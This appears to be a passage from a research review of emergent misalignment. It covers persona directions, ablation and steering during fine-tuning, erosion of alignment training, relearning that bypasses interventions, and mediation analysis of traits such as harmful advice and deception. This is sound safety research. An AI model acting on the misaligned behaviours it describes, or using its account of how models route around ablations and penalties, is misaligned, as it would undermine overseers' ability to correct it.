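where each piece responds to one input direction w and writes along one output direction u, and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first R pieces gives a change of rank R. If fine-tuning had merely taught each matrix to write along v, the change would be vwᵀ and a single piece would suffice.

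Drake and Eberstadt tried this with the weights of the 32B model trained on bad medical advice. The more pieces they kept, the more misaligned the model became, and with up to 256 pieces it approached the full rate. A model trained on good medical advice stayed near zero misalignment at the ranks they tested. So the misalignment doesn't come from one simple change to each matrix. Part of the rise might be due to the update's size rather than its rank, since keeping more pieces also makes the update larger. Scaling the truncated updates up to the original size would help separate the two.

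Ablating one direction in the activations of this same kind of model removed about half of its misalignment. That is hard to explain if the hundreds of pieces of the weight change have nothing in common, although we would expect diffuse damage to be spread out in this way. Many different weight changes can contribute to one component of the activations, as in the example where a write along u ends up as a component along v. The evidence fits a model in which a large part of a complicated weight change acts through the persona direction and another large part bypasses it.

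### Steering away during training makes matters worse

Drake and Eberstadt found, surprisingly, that subtracting the persona direction during training increased misalignment. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the direction. Averaged over three seeds, the trained model gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time without steering and 49.7% with strong steering away from the persona. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in every seed. Steering along random directions of the same norm gave 15.5% to 19.4%, below the rate without steering.

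Drake and Eberstadt explain this as compensation. Suppose that the model fits the bad advice best when its component along v is c. If steering adds α during training, the weights only have to supply

s = c − α

With c = 2 and no steering, the weights learn to supply 2. If steering subtracts 4 (α = −4), the weights have to supply 6 to reach the same total. When steering stops after training, that 6 remains, and the model is more misaligned than if it had been trained without steering. With α = 2, the weights need to supply nothing, which is how adding a persona vector during fine-tuning can prevent a trait.

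The result at the intermediate steering strength fits this account. In the seed for which Drake and Eberstadt report two strengths, the rate rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at the lower strength and 51.2% at the higher. A more direct check would be to measure the final model's component along v with the steering off. If training compensates for the steering, this component should be larger than after ordinary fine-tuning and should grow with the amount subtracted.

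If compensation is the right explanation, the result suggests that v is involved in how the misalignment forms. We would not expect training to make up for the loss of a direction that didn't help the model fit the data, and subtracting random directions did not produce this response. The experiment also shows that subtracting v is a bad way to prevent misalignment.

Ablation shouldn't cause the same response, because it sets the component to zero at the chosen layers no matter how much of it the weights produce. Producing more would therefore have no effect at those layers. Nadaf makes the same distinction when comparing the two experiments.

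Drake and Eberstadt conclude instead that removing the direction works when the harmful data are covert, like insecure code, and can backfire when they are overt, like bad medical advice. Their experiments can't establish this, because they ablated the direction in the code experiment and subtracted it in the medical one. Nadaf's projection did prevent misalignment from overtly bad advice about finance and sport, so the choice of operation explains the pattern at least as well as the choice of data. However, Nadaf used LoRA on a 14B model, while Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7B model. Ablating the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would settle the question.

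### Ablation that keeps the narrow task

Training on insecure code avoids the scoring problem in Nadaf's experiment, because researchers can grade the security of the code separately from the alignment of ordinary answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, ablated the persona direction in the later layers at every training step, and then tested the model without ablation. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction of the same norm and 4.75% with no ablation during training. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random-direction control.

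Here the model still seems to perform the narrow task while its broad misalignment decreases, as expected if v links the two but is not essential to the task. The drop from 35 misaligned answers in 800 to about 13 is unlikely to be sampling error, but it comes from a single seed.

The claim that the task survives depends on comparison with the random control. In a companion experiment, an ordinary LoRA run wrote insecure code 27.8% of the time, apparently on the same measure. If the figures are comparable, ablating either the persona direction or a random one during training removed more than half of the model's narrow skill, and the persona direction removed only slightly more. Some of the remaining difference in misalignment could then reflect weaker learning, though the random control lost nearly as much skill and stayed almost as misaligned as the ordinary run.

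Drake and Eberstadt took the method from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Steering out-of-distribution generalization with concept ablation fine-tuning*. Researchers look for unwanted concepts in a model's activations, using principal components or SAE features, and project them out throughout fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, using directions from principal components. Drake and Eberstadt themselves used one persona direction and cut misalignment by a factor of less than three.

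The difference might mean that a set of directions captures more of what links the narrow task to the broad behaviour than one direction does. It could equally come from the choice of models, since neither was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Concept ablation is also circular in the way Nadaf set out to avoid, because its directions come from a model that fine-tuning has already made misaligned.

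### Redundancy and relearning

Nadaf's two main results still need reconciling. Blocking the subspace during training left no misalignment, while removing it afterwards left almost two-thirds.

One possible reason is that the finished model has several routes to the same behaviour. If harmful answers depend on h·v + h·u and fine-tuning has raised both terms, ablating v leaves the contribution of u. Nadaf's test of a simpler model, whose misalignment came from a single steering direction, is consistent with this. With the persona subspace projected out, none of the model's 2,800 answers were misaligned. Projection can therefore remove misalignment completely when there is only one route, provided that the model was clearly misaligned to begin with.

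But if u can also produce the behaviour, the model should have learned to use it when trained without v. Perhaps u becomes useful only after the model has started to move along v, so blocking v also prevents the model from using u. Or perhaps the blocked model never learned the bad advice, in which case we can't infer anything from the absence of an alternative route. The lost adherence is consistent with both explanations.

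Alternatively, the removal after training may be too weak. Nadaf projects out the subspace at three layers, and a finished model can write into it again above layer 30. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation at every layer removed more misalignment than their ablation in one band, although the lower coherence makes the comparison less clear. However, the layers above 30 were also left unblocked during Nadaf's blocked training, and the model didn't use them to get around the block.

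Relearning is a different process, in which continued training restores a behaviour that an intervention had suppressed. Nadaf describes two published cases. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features linked to misalignment during training, but the misalignment returned in a second pass through the data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction, and the model learned to produce the trait through other directions. Both results suggest that models can learn to produce a behaviour without relying on any one direction, and will do so when it helps them fit the training data.

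Nadaf's projection was more robust. After a second pass through the data, 0.024% of the blocked model's answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% for an ordinary fine-tune. The projection removes several dimensions instead of penalizing their use, which may be why training didn't bypass it. But narrow adherence was still 0.000 after the second pass, so the model had not relearned the bad financial advice. A better test would keep training with the projection in place until the model matches an ordinary fine-tune on the narrow task, using a measure that doesn't depend on alignment scores, and then count its misaligned answers.

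## Recognising general damage and eroded alignment

A clear example of general damage would help in judging the misalignment that remains after ablation. Wang and colleagues came across a probable example when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text.

### Human-written training data

In most emergent-misalignment experiments, a language model wrote the bad training answers on request. Wang and colleagues tested whether the mistakes in ordinary human text would have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions from public code, on poor solutions to maths problems, and on faulty questions and answers, some of which mentioned a graph the model couldn't see. For comparison, they used secure functions, good solutions, sound questions and answers, and several ordinary maths and coding datasets.

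Some of these models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but the pattern differed from the one bad advice produces. Misalignment rose with incoherence, both across models and during training. The bad datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently. Feature 10, the "toxic persona" feature, was not very active. Among models that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

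This cut removes whole models. The usual coherence threshold, which removes single answers, would not have been enough here because the misaligned answers had already passed as coherent. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned ones 2% of the time. Asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". Wang and colleagues suspect that training made the model's output garbled and provocative, and that some of it happened to be harmful and clear enough for the grader to call misaligned.

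The wording of the data seems to matter more than its content. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the datasets, often with changes that are hard to spot, training on the new versions produced less incoherence and less misalignment. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model shaped by reinforcement learning performs poorly after it is trained to imitate text unlike its own.

A limit on incoherence can exclude models that have acquired a bad character, though, because a model can become incoherent at the same time. Drake and Eberstadt's most misaligned insecure-code model, which had the smallest LoRA adapter, gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and coherent answers 79% of the time. A 5% limit on incoherent answers would exclude it, even though it had moved further towards the persona direction than the models with larger adapters.

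The coherence limit can also fail to exclude cases that don't look like emergent misalignment. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and 7% of its answers were misaligned before these experiments. Fine-tuning it on harmless human data, or on code written to cheat tests, raised that rate to as much as three times its original level while the answers stayed coherent. But the misaligned answers were mostly of kinds the model already gave, such as unsolicited insults and reckless instructions. Fine-tuning the same model on bad synthetic advice made it misaligned across all the test categories. These cases could therefore be distinguished by the breadth of the change, but not by coherence.

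### The erosion account

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code undoes the effects of earlier alignment training, so the base model's behaviour returns. Unlike diffuse damage, this erosion has a definite direction, back towards the base model. It could also shift many traits at once, because the same stage of training shaped them all. Giordani thinks that alignment depends on a shared dimension of the model's activations, in which case erosion would itself be a form of trait coupling. The persona account differs in that the shared mechanism gives the model a bad character rather than removing good behaviour that training had added.

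Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned (instruct) model, and the instruct model after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each model gave to a fixed harmful answer, in which the speaker wishes to kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure-code models gave it similar probabilities, and the instruct model gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", the instruct model strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread probability more widely, including to "control" and "erase". Giordani reports that the pattern holds across datasets.

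Two models can give the same answer a similar probability for different reasons, so this resemblance doesn't show that the insecure-code model simply lost its alignment. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on harmless data, whose probabilities might have shifted the same way.

A second experiment compared the insecure-code dataset with the teaching dataset, which differs only in how the user frames the request. For each example, Giordani computed the gradient for some of the instruct model's weights. The gradients were often similar within a dataset but often unrelated or opposed between the two. Giordani infers that the two framings push the model in different and potentially opposing directions.

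The opposition between the gradients may be partly an artefact, because Giordani subtracted a mean before comparing them. If that mean was the average over both datasets, subtracting it would make even similar gradients look opposed. Suppose the average gradients are (10, 1) for one dataset and (10, −1) for the other, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

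Nadaf made a related measurement on a smaller Qwen model, calculating how much the first training step on each dataset would raise the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Across 75 groups of prompts, the values for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. The step on insecure code would raise the preference more, but only by about 7% of the shared effect. So the user's framing does change what the model learns, but the difference is small at the start of training.

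The erosion account also predicts that a model with little alignment training should have little alignment to lose. But the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice as the safety-trained version did. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice: the base model, which has no instruction tuning, and the instruct model. The base model then gave misaligned answers 21.3% of the time and the instruct model 22.1%. Base models can pick up some good behaviour from their pre-training text, so fine-tuning could still erode that. Still, the near-equal rates are hard to explain if most of the misalignment comes from undoing instruction tuning.

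### Measuring erosion and persona separately

Drake and Eberstadt tested the two accounts by measuring how far each fine-tuned model had moved along two axes. The alignment axis A is the average difference in activations between the instruct model and the base model. The persona axis P is their usual persona direction. With Δ again standing for the average change in activations, the two measurements are

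erosion: cos(Δ, A), which is negative when the model moves back towards the base model

amplification: cos(Δ, P), which is positive when it moves towards the persona

The axes are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 in the instruct model, so movement along one is a poor guide to movement along the other. Drake and Eberstadt trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on secure or insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

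| Starting model and training | Erosion | Amplification | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, LoRA, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| Instruct, LoRA, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | about 0.1% |
| Instruct, full, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Instruct, full, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | about 0.2% |
| Base, LoRA, insecure code | smaller, no clear pattern | +0.15 | 1.8% |

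All four instruct models had moved back towards the base model by about the same proportion of their total change. On this plot, only LoRA training on insecure code moved a model towards the persona, and only those models were noticeably misaligned. Averaged over four seeds, full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona whether the code was secure or not.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that emergent misalignment is amplification, not erosion. Their best evidence is the fully fine-tuned models, which stayed aligned even though they had eroded as far as any other. In absolute terms they had eroded further, because their total change was roughly twice as large as under LoRA. Moving far towards the base model is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. The last row suggests that it isn't necessary either, because that model started as a base model and had no instruction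 tuning to undo.

The result is weaker evidence against a narrower form of erosion. Instruction tuning changes format, tone and length as well as safety, and A combines all of these. A model could move a long way back along A by losing its chat style while keeping its safety training, and a model that lost only the safety-related part might barely move along A. Format is a particular concern because Drake and Eberstadt trained every model on plain text without chat markup, which is closer to a base model's usual input. The plain format alone could account for much of the movement along A, which is more plausible given Nakamura's finding that markup inflates differences between base and chat models.

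A more precise test would replace A with an axis for safety alone. One candidate is the part of the instruct–base difference that appears on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, which Nakamura isolated with a second subtraction. If fine-tuning on insecure code erodes that part and fine-tuning on secure code doesn't, the erosion account could still hold in a more specific form.

Drake and Eberstadt built the persona axis from LoRA models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so it isn't surprising that those models score positively on it. The result replicated across five seeds, which makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't remove the circularity. The movement is also small, since a cosine of 0.11 means that about 1% of the squared length of Δ lies along P, compared with 56 to 64% along A.

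A more serious gap is that the plot covers only models trained on code, even though bad medical advice causes far more misalignment under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may avoid the persona when the training data is code but not when it is medical advice. In a separate measurement, Drake and Eberstadt found that bad medical advice moved activations much more along a persona axis than along an unrelated one, and that good medical advice had a much weaker effect. Adding models trained on medical advice to the plot would show whether erosion also fails to distinguish good advice from bad when the behavioural difference is large.

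### How far harmless training moves a model

The comparison with secure code matters because harmless fine-tuning can change a model a lot. Nadaf measured how much training raises the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Bad data spread over four topics raised it by 128.2 nats on average, where each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Harmless data, matched for quantity and spread, raised it by 115.2 nats, or 90% as much. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were judged misaligned after bad data and 1.0% after harmless data.

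The two measures can diverge because any full answer is usually very improbable. A rise of 115.2 nats multiplies a probability by about 10⁵⁰. If a misaligned answer starts at one in 10¹⁰⁰, it ends at about one in 10⁵⁰, and in practice the model will still never write it. Almost any training on answers to questions could also make other answers in a similar style more probable, whatever advice they contain.

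The log-probability of aligned answers also rises, but subtracting that change does little to separate the bad data from the harmless data. Nadaf's figures imply a net shift towards misaligned answers of about 44 nats for the bad data and 38 for the harmless data. The same problem appears at the first training step, where a step on ordinary harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019). A random direction, with a cosine of about 0.000003, is therefore too weak a baseline for this measure.

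A model fine-tuned on insecure code may give a harmful answer a higher probability than the instruct model does, but so might a model fine-tuned on harmless text. This weakens Giordani's evidence from probabilities. The same caution applies to experiments that steer or ablate a direction and measure the effect by the probabilities of prepared answers. These experiments need a harmlessly fine-tuned model for comparison as well as a control direction, and preferably some answers that the model writes itself.

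Judged answers are a better measure, but harmless training also affects them, by an amount that varies between models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four large models on secure and insecure code and had GPT-4o score their alignment from 0 to 100. The last column shows the fall in score after secure code divided by the fall after insecure code.

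| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code | Share of the fall that secure code also caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | none |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 15% |

About a third of Qwen3-235B's decline is unrelated to the security of the code. Costa and Vicente used full fine-tuning for the GPT models and LoRA for the Qwen models, so the cause may be the training method rather than the model family. In either case, comparing a fine-tuned model only with its original would overstate how much of the change requires a persona to explain.

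Fine-tuning on some harmless data produces clear misalignment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological material, repeating earlier experiments by Woodruff and by Bostock. Of the coherent responses, 5.88% were misaligned after the aesthetic data and 4.52% after the scatological data. As a rough comparison, Vetter and colleagues found up to about 27% misaligned responses when they fine-tuned the same model on harmful advice.

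Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline for what an unusual but benign dataset can do. The rates fit general damage, because the data contains no harmful recommendations and training still weakened the model's good behaviour. But they could also fit the persona account, since a model might associate strange tastes and crude jokes with an author who is provocative or contemptuous of convention. Measuring how far these models have moved along a persona direction fixed in advance, and then ablating that direction, would help decide between the explanations. If the models have barely moved along it and the misalignment remains after ablation, general damage or erosion is the better explanation.

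### Degraded representations of characters

Damage could also affect the part of the model that represents characters. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, in which the model gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping each one consistent. On the usual persona account, fine-tuning changes which character the assistant plays and leaves the model's other characters intact. Collapse would make the model worse at playing any character, and Costa and Vicente think the two changes may happen together.

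Each model was told to play 100 different characters. Each character answered a 30-question questionnaire about moral values ten times, with ratings from 0 to 5, giving 30,000 ratings per model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratings moved towards the ends of the scale in all four models. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

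The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation across the ten repetitions. Robustness fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. This means the standard deviation rose roughly fourfold after insecure code and two-and-a-half-fold after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning on code of either kind.

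The remaining variation was wider after insecure code, however. Most answers that varied after secure code did so by a single point, while those that varied after insecure code more often did so by two or more. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes gave nearly opposite answers to the same question while playing the same character. Its highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none in the original model.

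A general loss of ability doesn't explain well why the traits shift together. None of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on the MMLU knowledge test, although 228 questions may be too few to detect a loss of a few points. GPT-4o also answered all 300 simple table-lookup questions correctly after either kind of fine-tuning, using the same response format as the questionnaire. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice reduced robustness by 38 to 47% in two Qwen models, compared with 26% for good medical advice.

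But a single persona could produce the same behaviour without any collapse. If the fine-tuned model sometimes answered as the character in the prompt and sometimes as a villain, its ratings would become more extreme and less repeatable, even if it still represented all 100 characters accurately.

Costa and Vicente therefore looked at the activations too. They gave the three versions of Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt. They then computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the characters vary along:

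PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio was lower after insecure code than in the original model or after secure code, most clearly in the final layers. They had only one training run for each kind of code, so the difference might not replicate.

The ratio can fall either because the model has lost directions of variation or because one direction has grown. If the characters vary equally along four directions, with variances (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4. Losing two directions gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and a ratio of 2. Amplifying one direction gives (4, 1, 1, 1) and a ratio of about 2.6, even though all the original variation is still there. If training on insecure code made the model exaggerate how good or bad each character is, the ratio would therefore fall without any collapse. Comparing the separate variances before and after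 training would show which has happened. If one variance has grown, the next step would be to check whether its direction matches the persona direction and whether ablating it restores the moderate ratings.

If representations of characters do degrade, interventions on a persona direction become harder to interpret. An intervention might fail to change a model's behaviour because the model can no longer express characters clearly, even if the direction is right. Running a questionnaire like this one before and after the intervention would reveal that problem.

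### Training beyond the task

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to training that continues after the model has learned its task. They fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They measured the difference in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of each model, which removes harm that both kinds of training cause. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference with both seeds. Three other models did with one seed.

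In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task of writing insecure code by the last saved checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. In five of those runs they had learned at least 90%, though one of the Qwen3-235B runs had learned only 75%. GPT-4o's checkpoints weren't available, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

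Early stopping may be useful in practice, but the late onset doesn't favour damage over coupling. The secure-code models trained for just as long, so length of training can't be the whole cause. A shared direction could also produce a late onset. The dose curve starts flat, so a model might move steadily along the direction from the first step and misbehave only once it had moved far enough. The onset may also be earlier than it looks, since a small difference can exist for some time before it is statistically significant. Tracking the component along a persona direction at every checkpoint would show whether it grows during the apparently safe period.

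Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (r = −0.60), which they suggest fits erosion. This is weak evidence for erosion, because a model that starts with a high score can drop further whatever the cause. They acknowledge that the correlation may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Truthfulness and alignment may fail partly independently. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on the sentence completions. After medical fine-tuning of the open-weight models, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases, and the unwanted change was harder to separate from the task than with code. But unequal changes on tests with different scales don't show that the traits have separate causes.

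### The length of the training answers

An incidental property of the data can also produce what looks like a lasting change in the model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples realigned it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. The safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant.

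The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the realigned model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance depended on the dataset. Their account of the realignment is less consistent. They report in the abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but in a figure caption they describe realignment soon after the lengths were matched. The experiments cover one model and mainly one dataset, and they don't establish why length matters. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the safe phase may have amounted to more training than the number of examples suggests.

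If the harmless training data has longer answers than the harmful data, a direction taken from the difference between the two fine-tuned models' activations will partly reflect length. Length can also affect a direction taken from two sets of responses, so researchers should match the training answers for length as well as the responses.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights during training, which earlier work had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. They saw one around step 200 of the first risky phase, but not in later phases. A sign that appears once and doesn't track later changes in behaviour is poor evidence of a mechanism, so researchers should follow any candidate direction through the first fine-tune, realignment and renewed misalignment.

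## Measuring the effect on several traits

A fall in a single pooled score can't show that traits are coupled, because the same fall can come from different changes in the traits. Suppose a misalignment score pools equal numbers of questions about harmful advice and deception, and a fine-tuned model misbehaves on 20% of each. Removing a candidate direction cuts the score to 10%. Both rates may have fallen to 10%, which would mean that both traits depend partly on the direction. But harmful advice may instead have stopped altogether while deception stayed at 20%, which would mean that deception doesn't depend on the direction at all.

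A test for coupling has to score each trait separately:

1. Choose the traits in advance, along with some ordinary abilities such as answering exam questions.
2. Build a direction v from one trait, for example harmful advice, and keep it fixed.
3. Score every trait in the original model, in the fine-tuned model, in the fine-tuned model without v, and in the fine-tuned model without a control direction.
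4. For each trait, work out how much of the shift disappears with v, and subtract the amount that disappears with the control.
5. Repeat with directions built from the other traits.

If removing a direction v built from harmful advice also undoes most of the rise in deception, the two traits share some internal mechanism. If removing each trait's direction undoes only the rise in that trait, the traits probably rose through separate mechanisms. Testing v on deception also reduces the risk of circularity, because no deceptive answers were used to build it.

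### Total effect, indirect effect and mediated share

Step 4 relies on causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) work out what this analysis measures inside a transformer in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They compare one model's activations on two prompts, but the same definitions apply to an original model O and a fine-tuned model F.

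The mediator here is the component of the activations along v. Let Yᵢ(O) and Yᵢ(F) be the rates of trait i in the two models, and let Yᵢ(F, m_O) be the rate when F runs with that component held at its value in O. Then

total effect: TEᵢ = Yᵢ(F) − Yᵢ(O)

natural indirect effect: NIEᵢ = Yᵢ(F) − Yᵢ(F, m_O)

raw share: NIEᵢ / TEᵢ

The mediated share is the raw share minus the share that a control removal undoes.

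Ablation only approximates the natural indirect effect, because it sets the component to zero and not to its value in the original model. If the component is 2 in the original and 5 in the fine-tuned model, ablation removes 5 even though fine-tuning added only 3. A closer match to the definition is

h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h_O·v)v

where h_O comes from the original model reading the same tokens. A simpler check is to ablate v in the original model too. If that also lowers the trait, some of the drop in the fine-tuned model has nothing to do with fine-tuning.

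The share of the shift that ablation removes is also different from the relative reduction in the rate, which many studies report. The two are nearly equal when the original rate is close to zero, as it is for most harmful behaviour. They differ more for a trait such as flattery, which ordinary models already show. If fine-tuning raises flattery from 30% to 40% and ablation brings it back to 30%, ablation has undone the whole shift, but the relative reduction is only 25%.

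### A worked example

In this invented example, fine-tuning has raised three traits, and researchers have removed v and then a random direction.

| Trait | Original | Fine-tuned | Without v | Without a random direction | Raw share | Control share | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 2% | 22% | 7% | 21% | 75% | 5% | 70% |
| Deception | 5% | 25% | 10% | 24% | 75% | 5% | 70% |
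| Flattery | 30% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

For harmful advice, the total effect is 22 − 2 = 20 points. Removing v reduces this effect by 22 − 7 = 15 points, or 75%. Removing the random direction reduces it by 1 point, or 5%, so the mediated share is 75% − 5% = 70%.

Most of the rise in harmful advice and most of the rise in deception depend on v, as one would expect if v couples them. Flattery also rose, but nearly all of that rise remains without v, so it needs another explanation. A second direction might cause it, the training answers might have been flattering, or the model might be damaged. Averaging the three traits would hide this difference. The average rises from 12.3% to 29.0% and falls to 18.7% without v, which gives a mediated share of 58% after subtracting the control. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that v explains more than half of the rise in each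 trait.

The flattery figure is also much less certain than the others. With 1,000 independent answers in each condition, the 95% interval on the raw share runs from about 60 to 90% for harmful advice and from about −33 to 53% for flattery, even if the total effects are known exactly. The share is unstable when the total effect is small, because the total effect is the denominator. If fine-tuning had raised flattery by one point and ablation had lowered it by two, the share would be 200%. For traits that barely moved, it is better to report the change in points.

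Some traits shift under any fine-tuning, so the test also needs a control trained on neutral data. Hunter and colleagues trained three models on question-and-answer data designed to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did. In the invented example, if harmless data had raised flattery from 30% to 38%, only two of the ten points would be due to the bad data, and we could hardly expect v to account for the other eight.

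A single mechanism can produce unequal shares. Suppose one component drives both harmful advice and deception, but harmful advice appears once the component passes 2 and deception only once it passes 4. Fine-tuning raises the component to 5. If an incomplete removal leaves it at 3, deception disappears and harmful advice doesn't change, so the shares are 100% for deception and 0% for harmful advice. Researchers can check for this by removing v in steps and plotting each trait against the amount that remains.

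### When mediators interact

It is tempting to measure the shares for several directions and add them up, expecting a total of 100%. That works only if the directions don't interact. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model along two directions, u and v, and raises harmful advice from 2% to 22%. The rates after removal depend on how the two combine:

| How u and v combine | Neither removed | u removed | v removed | Both removed |
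|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 22% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Either is enough | 22% | 22% | 22% | 2% |

If both are necessary, each has a raw share of 100%, and the shares add up to 200%. If either is enough on its own, each has a share of 0%, although removing both undoes the whole effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for this. For two mediators it reduces to

effect of removing both = NIE(u) + NIE(v) + interaction

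In the first row, 20 = 20 + 20 − 20. In the second, 20 = 0 + 0 + 20. With more mediators, every group of two or more has its own interaction term. The ten features that Wang and colleagues selected in GPT-4o could have 1,013 such terms, so measuring each feature alone doesn't determine their combined effect.

Real models contain such backups. GPT-2, an early language model, can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To do this, it relies on certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some other heads have little effect when researchers disable them one at a time, but take over when the main ones are disabled. Disabling all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name less than disabling only the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task. A persona direction could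 have similar backups, so a low mediated share is weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter.

Adding a direction and removing it also measure different things. Adding v to the original model, by as much as fine-tuning did, gives what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect:

PIEᵢ = Yᵢ(O, m_F) − Yᵢ(O)

The natural indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus an interaction between v and everything else that fine-tuning changed. (Judea Pearl used the name "natural indirect effect" for what this report calls the pure indirect effect.) If the effect requires both u and v, adding v alone does nothing, while removing v eliminates the whole effect.

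The interaction tends to be small when the two conditions are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that when two prompts differed by a single word, both measures ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For prompts that differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2. An original and a fine-tuned model may not be similar in this sense, but subtracting the matched-dose result from the removal result gives the interaction directly for each trait.

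### Different features move different behaviours

The most direct evidence on separate traits comes from GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues tested it on a broader set of prompts, sorted by type of misbehaviour, and called the resulting scores a misalignment profile. They then steered the original model with each of their ten features.

Steering with the "toxic persona" feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with the "sarcasm/satire" feature did increase factual errors. This is an intervention, since only the steering changed. It shows that the "toxic persona" feature, the strongest one known, doesn't control every behaviour that goes wrong after fine-tuning on bad advice.

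But the models were trained directly on data full of wrong answers, so their factual errors could come from ordinary learning of the task even if the toxic persona causes the broad misbehaviour. A better test of coupling would compare two behaviours that are both absent from the training data.

Wang and colleagues also measured the profiles of the fine-tuned models. Models trained on insecure code more often produced talk of control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers were less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd answers than models trained on blatantly wrong ones. None of these profiles matched that of any single feature.

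A mixture of features might still account for them. Suppose steering with one feature adds 20 points of illegal recommendations and no factual errors, while steering with another adds 4 points of illegal recommendations and 20 of factual errors. A fine-tuned model with increases of 12 and 10 matches neither feature but is exactly halfway between them. The features' activity gives some support to this idea. The "sarcasm in fiction" feature, which most readily produces absurd answers under steering, was more active in models trained on blatantly wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers. This is only a correlation, from one training run per dataset. Researchers would have to suppress the feature in those models and score each behaviour again to show that it causes the absurd answers.

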